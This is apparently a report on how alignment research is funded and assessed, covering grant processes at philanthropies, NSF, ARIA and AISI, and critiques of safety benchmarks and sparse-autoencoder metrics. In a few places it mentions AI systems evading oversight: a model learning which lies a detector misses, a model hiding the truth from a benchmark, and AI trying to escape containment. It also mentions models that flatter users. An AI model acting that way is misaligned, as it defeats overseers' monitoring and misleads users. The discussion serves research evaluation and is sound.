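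Some rejected applicants think this process is too informal. The most detailed criticism comes from the head of an AI policy group that closed after several funders turned it down. The critic complains that the main funders don't score applications against published criteria, and that their rejection letters give applicants little idea of what they could have done better. Many grantmakers used to be researchers, and few have worked at a conventional foundation, so they may unknowingly favour work that resembles their own. The critic wants funders to publish criteria with points for each, but let grantmakers overrule the total if they explain why in writing.

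The critic had lost funding and was writing mainly about policy work. But Open Philanthropy's description of its 2025 list suggests that the concern about familiarity applies to technical research too.

Grantmakers give several reasons for not publishing targets or criteria. Grantees might pursue published targets instead of doing useful work, for example by holding many pointless meetings with officials because meetings count towards a target. Estimates of how much a project reduces the risk of catastrophe are so uncertain that some grantmakers would rather rely on qualitative judgement. One fund deliberately employs people with different principles, so it has no single set of criteria to publish.

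Formal assessment may also take time that applicants don't have. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. Coefficient gave them money to start an organisation, and Brewer thinks it would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly.

These replies are stronger as arguments against fixed targets than against written criteria. A grantmaker can record in a few minutes why a proposal scored badly for feasibility, without promising money to anyone who reaches a certain number. After a few hundred decisions, the funder could check whether theoretical proposals were nearly always rejected for feasibility, and whether the reasons held up. Rejected applicants would also learn something from their scores.

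When competent people disagree, funding decisions depend on whose judgement the funder uses, even if it has written criteria. This happened at both the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute had eight criteria and expert reviewers, but Amodei's presence still seems to have changed which projects won. Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's work in great detail, then more than doubled its support when one respected researcher liked a result that the outside reviewers hadn't seen.

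Funders often handle disagreement among grantmakers by averaging their scores. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder of AI safety, has asked its grantmakers to score applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, at one point 2.9. Under that threshold, a proposal with three scores of 3 would pass, while one with scores of 5, 4 and −1 would fail with an average of 2.7, although two of the three grantmakers preferred it to the first.

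### Giving each evaluator a share

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, tries to avoid this through its S-Process, short for "simulation process". In the 2024 round, twelve recommenders evaluated the applications (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024).

The procedure works as follows:

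1. Each recommender says how valuable the first dollar to an applicant would be, and how much money the applicant could receive before another dollar would be worth nothing. They can also adjust how quickly the value falls in between.
2. The recommenders read each other's notes, discuss the applications and revise their numbers.
3. The funder rates the recommenders in the same way, by saying how valuable it would be to let each of them direct the first dollar and how quickly that value falls as they direct more.
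4. A computer program allocates a small sum, such as $1,000, to the recommender whom the funder currently rates highest. It passes that sum to the applicant whom this recommender currently values most. Both values then fall a little, and the program repeats the step until the money runs out.
5. The funder looks at the result and can change the final amounts.

Suppose a funder has $600,000, three applicants, and two recommenders it trusts equally, so each recommender directs $300,000. The first recommender thinks agent foundations is worthless, and the second thinks it is the best option.

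| Applicant | First recommender: value of first dollar (falls to zero at) | Second recommender: value of first dollar (falls to zero at) | Average first-dollar value | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability laboratory | 8 ($400,000) | 4 ($400,000) | 6 | $200,000 |
| Benchmark team | 6 ($300,000) | 4 ($300,000) | 5 | $100,000 |
| Agent-foundations group | 0 | 9 ($600,000) | 4.5 | $300,000 |

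The first recommender's first $100,000 goes to the laboratory, which lowers the value of another dollar there from 8 to 6. The laboratory and the benchmark team are then equally good uses of money, so they split the remaining $200,000. The second recommender's entire $300,000 goes to the agent-foundations group, because even after that another dollar there is worth 4.5, more than at either alternative. The group receives half of the total money despite having the lowest average score.

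Recommenders can't gain influence by exaggerating. If the second recommender multiplied every value by ten, the grants would stay the same, because the funder's ratings determine how much each recommender directs. But a recommender who expects a colleague to support the interpretability laboratory could still give it a low value and save their own share for something else. If everyone did this, a project they all liked could end up with too little money.

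The fund says the system generally favours projects "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that everyone finds acceptable. ARPA-E's managers similarly preferred proposals with one enthusiastic reviewer, but they applied this preference case by case, whereas the S-Process builds it into the calculation. Had Open Philanthropy used this procedure in 2016, Christiano could have directed some of its money to MIRI even if every other adviser wanted to give nothing.

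The 2024 results show how much the choice of recommenders matters. The fund divided them into a main track of six people and two tracks of three, one focused on fairness and the other on freedom. It recommended $19 million, including $11.8 million from the main track. Of the 80 recipients, 34 received nothing from the main track. MIRI's $54,000 came entirely from the freedom track, as did the $213,000 for the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation.

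The fund also calculated what an imaginary recommender with the average of everyone's values would do, and gave away $1.7 million on that basis. This was a small part of the total, most of which the fund distributed according to individual recommenders' enthusiasm.

A drawback of relying on individual enthusiasm is that one supporter is enough to fund a project most people think is harmful. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant they object to, as two did for one grant in 2024, but this doesn't stop the payment. The funder can stop it when making the final adjustments.

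The procedure also can't help an applicant whom no recommender values, or whose application never reaches the recommenders. According to the grant-listing site Granted AI, applicants in the 2026 round first had to win a "speculation grant", a smaller sum that the fund gives in advance. The recommenders may disagree, but the funder decides how much money each one directs. A funder who distrusted theorists could give them a small share or leave them out. With two recommenders who both preferred experiments, the agent-foundations group in the example would have received nothing.

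## What governments have asked of alignment research

Public agencies have their own staff, reviewers and political reasons for spending money, so they might support research that philanthropies pass over. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) asked researchers for AI systems with safety guarantees. ARIA, a British research agency modeled on DARPA, committed £59 million to one design for keeping AI under control, then abandoned part of the plan. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) invited researchers from almost any discipline to work on alignment.

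| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | Alignment Project (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $20m planned | £59m | £27m |
| Problem | AI systems may behave unsafely in unfamiliar conditions | At first, how to vouch for an AI system's actions; now, how to verify what AI builds | Misaligned AI could threaten "collective security" |
| Success measure | Developers can explain why a system is safe, with rigorous evidence | Working demonstrations in important domains | Milestones set for each project |
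| Who chooses | NSF staff, advised by outside reviewers | A programme director | AISI staff make a shortlist; a panel and the funders choose from it |

### Asking for guarantees

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) required applicants to state in plain English what it would mean for their whole system to be safe, list the conditions under which it would be safe, and explain how they would check this. NSF would not review proposals that left out a required section. It planned about 18 grants, each worth up to $1.5 million and lasting up to four years.

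The guarantee could rest on a mathematical proof or on rigorous testing. Suppose a team wants to show that a warehouse robot will hit somebody in fewer than one in a million movements. If the team tests three million randomly chosen movements and sees no collisions, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the robot meets this limit. But the result applies only to conditions like those in the test, which is why NSF wanted applicants to spell out their assumptions.

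Such a guarantee is much harder to write for a language model that might deceive its users, because researchers don't agree on a precise definition of deception and can't take a random sample of the situations that future models will face. The form of answer NSF required therefore suited robots better than chatbots. NSF did, however, count "competently achieving unintended objectives" as unsafe behaviour, which is close to the central problem of alignment, and it welcomed interpretability where a project needed it.

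NSF first awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Six of the project descriptions mention robotics, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous systems, and two are about generative AI. One of the generative AI projects, at Harvard, aimed to develop mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT wouldn't stray from their intended behaviour.

The required guarantees may not be the only reason for this mix. Engineers who work on robots and control systems already knew how to write safety specifications, so they may have sent more and better proposals. NSF may also have had these engineers in mind from the start. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from an NSF workshop, gives autonomous robots and clinical decisions as examples of areas where a lack of trust holds AI back.

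NSF's test of success was whether developers of future systems could explain, with evidence, why those systems were safe. Nobody can observe that within a three-year grant, so the test gave grantees no score to optimize.

### A model and a checker

ARIA also wanted guarantees, but it chose the method as well. Its original design would work roughly as follows for an electricity grid:

1. People and AI systems write a world model, a mathematical description of how the grid behaves and what is uncertain about it.
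2. People write a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout.
3. An AI system proposes a way to run the grid, together with a certificate, which is mathematical evidence that the proposal meets the specification.
4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate and blocks the proposal if the certificate is invalid.

ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper. It is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI system that makes the proposal or understand how it works.

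One type of certificate is a function V that gives every state of the grid a risk score of zero or more. It has to meet two conditions:

V ≥ 1 in every blackout state, and

the average of V one step later ≤ V now, in every other state.

The probability that the grid ever has a blackout is then no higher than V's starting value. To see why, suppose the probability were 5 per cent and we stop the clock whenever a blackout occurs. Those cases alone would eventually bring the average value of V to at least 0.05. But the average can never rise above its starting value, so a grid that starts at 0.001 has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a blackout, however long it runs. Finding a suitable V may take an enormous search, but checking one is much easier, so the AI can search while the checker stays simple.

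The certificate is only as reliable as the world model. If the model assumes that power lines fail independently, and a storm brings down several at once, the grid can fail even though the proof is correct. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann accepts that trust would come to depend on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA therefore funds tools that help people find gaps in them.

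The approach is easiest to apply where someone can write down a good model. ARIA's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), defined success as a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing electricity grids or designing clinical trials. The AI system had to beat existing operations on performance and robustness, in a setting where full use would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA hoped this would persuade scientists that AI with quantitative safety guarantees was achievable. The demonstration would have been weaker evidence about a general-purpose assistant, because nobody has a comparable model of everything such an assistant might affect.

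ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. The first covered the mathematical theory, the software, the tools for people to use it, and its governance. For the second, ARIA was to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. The third would apply the results.

The choice of architecture largely determined who could win the theory grants. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists mostly specialists in formal verification and category theory, the mathematical study of how structures fit together. It also includes Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical theory of learning agents is close to agent foundations. Open Philanthropy's 2021 deep-learning call would probably have excluded that work. But a researcher with a good idea for training more honest models would have had little to offer ARIA.

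### How ARIA changed its mind

According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), its programme directors have a great deal of freedom to set technical goals, redirect grantees and end projects that aren't working. They usually serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension.

David Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, used this freedom in 2025 to cancel the £18 million machine-learning grant, after ARIA had paid several teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls telling colleagues that the competition would probably produce no winner. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

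Dalrymple's reason was that AI companies' models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon exist anyway. If so, ARIA avoided paying for something it could have had for free. A committee bound by the published plan might have gone ahead with the grant. But the decision depended heavily on one person's forecast, and the teams had little warning that their work would go to waste.

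ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. In spring 2026 Dalrymple handed over to Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning. Ammann says the programme also changed course because countries had become less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper for powerful AI. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to produce software and control systems with proofs that they work, starting with cybersecurity.

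The current call for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that teams build security-critical software in eight-week cycles and a separate group attacks each finished system. This measure is demanding because a proof that addresses the wrong threat won't stop the attackers. The short cycles suit engineers who already have a working method more than theorists who need a year to find one.

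The change also took the programme further from alignment. It originally aimed to let a powerful AI system act without people having to trust it, but now it aims mostly to use AI to build more secure infrastructure. Tools for checking AI-written code would still help people supervise AI systems they don't trust. But Ammann notes that the plan's value depends on how aligned and reliable those systems are, and his list of things to monitor includes whether alignment methods will keep working. The programme therefore now depends partly on other people's alignment research, although its £59 million budget hasn't changed.

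### Inviting other disciplines

AISI's Alignment Project has two research goals. The first, AI control, is to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt to. The second, alignment, is to design systems that don't attempt such actions. A system that keeps trying to escape but remains contained would meet only the first goal.

UK AISI wrote in the introduction to *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it had focused on areas "that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". The agenda's eleven areas are arranged largely by discipline and include cryptography, economics and game theory, cognitive science, and learning theory, which studies mathematically what a system can learn from a given amount of data. It also covers interpretability, benchmarks and AI control, which the philanthropies already fund.

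This arrangement could make it easier for researchers to change topic. Myers found that scientists strongly prefer funding calls close to their past work, and an economist can answer a question about incentives without first learning to train a language model. For example, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won a grant to study which rules and information would make AI systems behave well. One of their questions is what happens if an AI system deliberately forgets some of what it has learned, which human employees can't do.

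It could also encourage researchers to relabel existing work as alignment research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford won a grant to test a training method that Silverstein had already helped to develop. It is meant to make training outcomes more predictable. They plan to test whether it also helps steer models towards aligned behaviour, and that part of the project will show whether the grant is funding alignment research or a better training method.

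AISI's list reflects its own expertise too. Many of the alignment questions concern debate because AISI's staff work on it. In debate, AI systems argue with each other so that a less capable judge can spot mistakes. AISI asked readers not to treat the extra detail in some areas as a sign of importance, much as Open Philanthropy did with its 2025 list. Applicants could propose something else, but those in the less detailed areas had to work out for themselves what AISI would find useful.

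The grant terms were less open to newcomers than the agenda was. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), applicants without evidence of successful work in their field were less likely to win. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six months to two years for others. Grants couldn't pay for training or a full doctorate, so a mathematician could get money to apply familiar tools to alignment but not to spend a year learning the subject first.

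AISI pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. A team awarded £450,000 over eighteen months would have to spend about £25,000 before receiving its first payment. Universities can usually manage this, but a small non-profit may struggle unless AISI agrees to pay some of the money in advance.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the 60 winners were chosen from more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. By February 2026, when AISI announced the awards, the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

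AISI's own researchers reviewed the first, short applications and chose 101 for the next stage. The original timetable allowed one week for this review. Each chosen team then spent several weeks improving its proposal with an AISI researcher. AISI excluded those researchers from the final panel, in case they favoured teams they had helped. This makes the final decision more independent, but about 95 per cent of the rejections came before it.

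AISI required applications to pass on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness, and the team's ability to deliver. This works against proposals with one great strength and one serious weakness. A theorist with an original idea but no clear route to practical use could fail, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process might have funded the same idea because one recommender loved it.

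The 41 shortlisted teams that lost would be worth tracking because they received weeks of expert help but no grant. If they later do nearly as much alignment research as the winners, that would fit Mancuso and Broström's suggestion that applying can matter more than winning.

In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer, but it did not open as planned. By August AISI had decided it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, though it still expects to offer other academic grants. In October the government allocated AISI £120 million for testing, research and standards, with no separate figure for alignment grants. For now, researchers whom the first round drew into alignment will have to find other funding when their grants end, and most of the other funders are philanthropies and companies.

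### What companies contribute

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. The UK government announced this in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which gives no figure for Microsoft. Amazon Web Services had offered up to £5 million in computing credits at the launch, according to the government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic also backed the project from the start, but the government published no amount for it.

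OpenAI probably had little influence on the questions in the first round, because it joined publicly on the day AISI announced the winners, five months after applications closed. It may have influenced the choice of projects, because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. Neither announcement explains whether OpenAI did so.

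Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". A pooled public fund is a reasonable way to pay for such teams, because a grantee who finds a flaw in OpenAI's methods doesn't have to ask OpenAI for the next grant. Grantees are less protected if the fund itself depends on OpenAI's money for its next round.

Private investors could also back for-profit applicants through the project in exchange for shares. These applicants have to develop something customers will buy, and AISI warned that their investors might worry about publishing commercially sensitive results. A product that detects faults in AI-written code could attract investors, whereas a proof that a popular safety method can't work probably wouldn't.

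Companies may give public programmes much more in services than in money. For a planned British biosecurity laboratory, OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits and technical support, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Both will also give the laboratory access to their models. If companies supported alignment research this way, academics could run experiments they can't afford now. But credits for one company's models would give academics a reason to study those models, and the credits may cost the company much less to provide than their stated value.

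### Does a security framing change the questions?

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker will look for the weakest point. Suppose a lie detector in the hypothetical deception programme catches 99 per cent of the recorded lies. If a model lies without regard to the detector, the detector will almost certainly catch it within a few lies, but a model that has learned which lies the detector misses can tell only those. A researcher who thinks of the model as an attacker will therefore care less about the detection rate and more about what the missed lies have in common.

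AI control is built on this assumption, so it fits easily into a programme about security. It might not have fitted into NSF's programme, which excluded research on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". NSF probably meant human attackers, but a team wanting to treat the AI system itself as the adversary couldn't have been sure its work would qualify.

AISI applied its security framing broadly enough to include slower or less dramatic problems, such as models that flatter their users. It also accepted projects on policy, and the economists' project would have made sense in a programme that never mentioned security. Ministers also justified the spending by describing distrust of AI as a barrier to its adoption. The security framing helped to explain AISI's funding and made room for control research, but it doesn't seem to have narrowed the rest of the agenda much. It had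 a larger effect at ARIA, where cybersecurity replaced electricity grids and clinical trials as the first application.

### Whose judgement does the money follow?

Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a quarter of the planned budget if that was its only contribution. It shared NSF's goals for the programme, but it could only observe the reviews, and NSF chose the winners. The resulting grants for robots and power systems look very different from Open Philanthropy's own awards for work on language models. Open Philanthropy therefore funded grants that reflected NSF's judgement rather than its own, though this doesn't show that NSF's choices were better.

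The Alignment Project is harder to classify. Coefficient Giving isn't among its named backers, but Schmidt Sciences and several smaller funders of AI safety are. Its seven advisers include Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, one of Coefficient's largest grantees, and Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit LawZero won one of the grants. They also include a psychologist and two theoretical computer scientists, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, who praised the search for provable guarantees. Another backer, ARIA, made the same search the centre of its own programme.

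Adding funders to a pool makes the funded research more diverse only if they judge proposals differently and can act on their own judgements. Suppose four funders each have a 30 per cent chance of liking an unusual proposal, independently of one another. The proposal has a 76 per cent chance of being funded if any one of them can fund it, but less than a 1 per cent chance if all four must agree. If all four rely on the same adviser, the chance is 30 per cent under either rule, because the extra funders add money but no new judgement.

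AISI could find out how much its judgement changed which research got funded by asking applicants which other funders they had approached with the same idea. If the philanthropies had already turned down many of the 60 winners, AISI is supporting research that would otherwise have struggled to find funding. If most winners already had philanthropic grants for similar work, AISI is mainly funding more of what the philanthropies had chosen.

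## Do the measures used in alignment research track safety?

Most funders of alignment research have let researchers choose their own measures of progress. Researchers have since closely checked two of those choices: safety benchmarks, and a pair of scores that interpretability researchers used to compare sparse autoencoders, which split up a model's internal activity.

Complaints about such measures often combine three claims that need separate evidence: the measure is flawed, researchers optimise it anyway, and a funder caused them to use it. Showing a flaw requires comparing the score with the thing it should track. Showing optimisation requires evidence that researchers changed their methods to get a better score. A funder's influence is the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence that researchers would have used a different measure if somebody else had paid them.

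### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A company can train a larger model, see its safety benchmark score rise, and announce progress on safety without doing anything specific to make the model safer. Critics call this safetywashing, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested which benchmarks allow it.

To give each model a single score for general ability, they first collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, from school mathematics to medical questions. They rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread, then calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varied most from model to model. It accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the benchmarks, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the rest. This capability score was 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B,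 one of the larger models, and −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

Next, Ren and colleagues checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on safety benchmarks. They used Spearman's correlation, which in its simplest form is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. If they rank 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on a truthfulness benchmark, the correlation is 0.9, and the benchmark adds little to what the capability score already showed. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the correlation is only 0.3.

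| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
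| GCG attacks | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

A higher score means a safer model on all these benchmarks, so the negative correlation for sycophancy means that more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general ability. For comparison, the benchmarks of general ability correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. TruthfulQA scores also rose with the amount of computing used in training (a correlation of 0.83), so a developer could expect to improve them just by training a bigger model.

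The high correlations are fairly reliable, but the low ones are imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. Some of the models also came from the same families, so they provide less evidence than 26 independent models would.

Sometimes a small change stops a measure from mixing a safety property with general ability. Two common scores are used for calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose model A is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence, while model B is right 95 per cent of the time and always states 99 per cent. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident. But B gets the better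 Brier score, 0.05 against 0.24 (lower is better), because it makes fewer mistakes. A score that compares only confidence with accuracy gives A an error of zero and B an error of four percentage points.

Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, accuracy correlated at 0.96 with the Brier score but at only 0.20 with a second calibration score. A funder who asked for "better calibration" without specifying the score could therefore end up paying for more accurate models.

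### When a correlated score still matters

Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can measure a real safety property even if its scores correlate with general capabilities. If a hospital uses a model to suggest doses, for example, patients benefit when a more capable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes. But Ren and colleagues object to using scarce safety research to improve scores on such a benchmark, because the next generation of models will probably score higher anyway. This matters to a philanthropic funder, who wants to pay for work that wouldn't otherwise happen.

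That argument depends on the correlation lasting. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' summary of the study, notes that TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models, and that they expected sycophancy to change in the same way. It also acknowledges that a benchmark may correlate with capability because it misses the cases in which more capable models aren't safer. For example, a model that knows the truth and has a reason to hide it could score very well on a test of common misconceptions, so the benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem, and making the model more capable wouldn't solve it.

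The correlations also compare different models, whereas researchers often test a method on one model. If a team raises a model's TruthfulQA score from 50 to 60 without changing its general ability, greater capability can't explain the gain. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to abandon such careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, the bias benchmark BBQ includes unambiguous questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones that test for bias. Scores on the unambiguous set correlate with capability at 0.77, and Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety result. This is evidence that a developer presented results on a flawed measure as progress, but not that researchers designed their methods to raise scores on it.

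The study also excludes benchmarks used only to check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. A strong correlation with capability is not a flaw in these benchmarks.

Later work has mostly widened the criticism. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critiques of AI benchmarks from the previous decade, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and lists safetywashing among the newer concerns. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half of these had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. Neither work recalculates the correlations for newer models, so the figures in the table describe the models of 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

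Branford and Kraft think benchmarks remain in use despite such criticism partly because high scores bring prestige, citations and trust, and partly because nobody has a better alternative. Only the first reason would count as metric lock-in.

### How researchers scored sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one, with perhaps 65,000 entries called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given piece of text. Researchers hope each feature will stand for something a person can recognise, such as French text or a request for something illegal.

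In its basic form, the autoencoder computes

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂h + b₂.

Here x is the model's activity, h is the list of features and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those features. Training adjusts the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The aim of training is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the features, so it favours using few of them, and λ sets how much this term counts.

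Researchers usually compared autoencoders on sparsity, meaning how many features were active at once, and on how well those features rebuilt the model's original activity. To score the reconstruction, they often fed it back into the model and measured how much worse the model predicted the next word. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 2.3 with the reconstruction, and rises to 10 if the activity is set to zero. The reconstruction then avoids 7.7 of the 8 points of error that zeroing the activity adds, so the autoencoder scores 96 per cent.

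These scores are convenient because they don't require a list of the model's true features, which nobody has. But an autoencoder could do well on both scores without explaining anything. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible state of the model its own feature. It would then rebuild the model's activity perfectly with only one feature active at a time.

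A less extreme failure does occur. Every pig is a mammal, so text about pigs should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. An autoencoder can activate one feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal other than a pig". This improves its sparsity, but anyone monitoring the feature that looks like "mammal" will miss the pigs. Someone monitoring a deception feature could miss a type of lie in the same way.

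Karvonen and colleagues, who helped to develop sparse autoencoders, report that most improvements to the method had aimed at better reconstruction for a given sparsity, and that many researchers defaulted to this goal despite its known limitations. This is good evidence that researchers working on sparse autoencoders optimised the measure.

### Tests on practical tasks

SAEBench scored more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures, including how well a single feature picks out a known concept and whether changing one fact in a model leaves related facts unchanged. For example, a good autoencoder should let researchers make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow features together, reconstructed the model's activity slightly worse than the leading designs, so a researcher who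 looked only at the old scores would have rejected it. Yet at the usual levels of sparsity, it did best on five of the eight measures.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested whether autoencoders beat simpler tools at probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to detect something such as the topic of a text. They chose difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels, where readable features might help most. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but the paper reports no consistent gain from adding them to a set of ordinary methods.

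Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a task closer to safety. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described training probes to detect harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, wordings that get a model to drop its safeguards. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected a probe limited to a few readable features to do better on the new jailbreaks because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

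An ordinary probe, which could use all of the model's activity, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe with a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training examples. A probe with about twenty features fitted them but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

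The team lowered the priority of research on improving sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It urged researchers still working on them to focus much less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. It still found autoencoders useful for exploration. They had revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples that a probe could have relied on instead of detecting harmfulness.

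Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on SAEBench, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might fail the experiment, because it tests whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. Marks argued that a fairer test would let a person read the features and remove the irrelevant ones before the classifier used them. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that probing was only one of several reasons for the decision. Nanda said that other practical uses had failed too, and that the few successes seemed contrived.

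Marks's objection weakens the probing result as evidence against sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't show that the old reconstruction scores tracked usefulness. Researchers had reduced reconstruction error for years and still had little idea which tasks the method would help with. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that their progress in 2024 could have been much faster if they had measured it on practical tasks.

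### The replacement measures have problems too

Researchers can check a measure directly by building artificial data whose true features they know. In one such test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but the result shows that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct data well and still miss most of the true features.

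*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two of SAEBench's measures failed similar checks. At some settings, their scores fell as an autoencoder trained for longer, which would imply that training makes autoencoders worse. Matryoshka had come out ahead on five measures, including these two, so the case for that design is weaker than it looked in 2025.

Chanin also trained four slightly different versions of one design three times each, to test whether the scores could distinguish them. Only seven of 34 scores differed clearly between versions, and four of those were the old reconstruction scores. On several others, a different version scored best in each round of training, so a researcher who ran the benchmark once would have picked a version more or less at random.

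Researchers could choose between steady scores of doubtful relevance and more relevant scores that were often too noisy to use. The most reliable new measure, from Kantamneni and Engels's probing work, uses 113 datasets, while the original SAEBench version used five. More data for each measure may solve part of the problem, though even this measure distinguished poorly between similar designs.

### Who prompted the change?

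Doubts about sparse autoencoders came mostly from the people who had built and used them. Nanda and two other members of the DeepMind team also co-wrote SAEBench. SAEBench acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy and was part of the MATS training programme, but this doesn't show that the funder suggested the project. Open Philanthropy's $40 million call of 2025 also encouraged work beyond sparse autoencoders, but it seems to have reflected doubts that researchers already had.

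There is also no evidence that a funder caused researchers to adopt the old scores, sparsity and reconstruction. Training already optimizes autoencoders for both, so researchers could report them with little extra work and might well have done so whoever paid them. DARPA's contests helped make ranking by a shared score normal in AI, but that doesn't explain why researchers chose these two.

In their work on safety benchmarks, Ren and colleagues suggest that some researchers describe capabilities research as safety research to appeal to grantmakers. This is plausible, but they don't test it. One test would be to compare how a team describes the same project in a grant application and in the published paper. Another would be to check whether teams with safety grants more often use safety benchmarks that correlate with capabilities than similar teams without such grants do.

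Funder involvement is better documented for a benchmark of capability. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. According to Branford and Kraft, the company and the benchmark's makers had agreed to keep their partnership private until then. This case shows that a company can fund a test that the public will use to judge its product, but it isn't evidence about who chose the measures used in alignment research.

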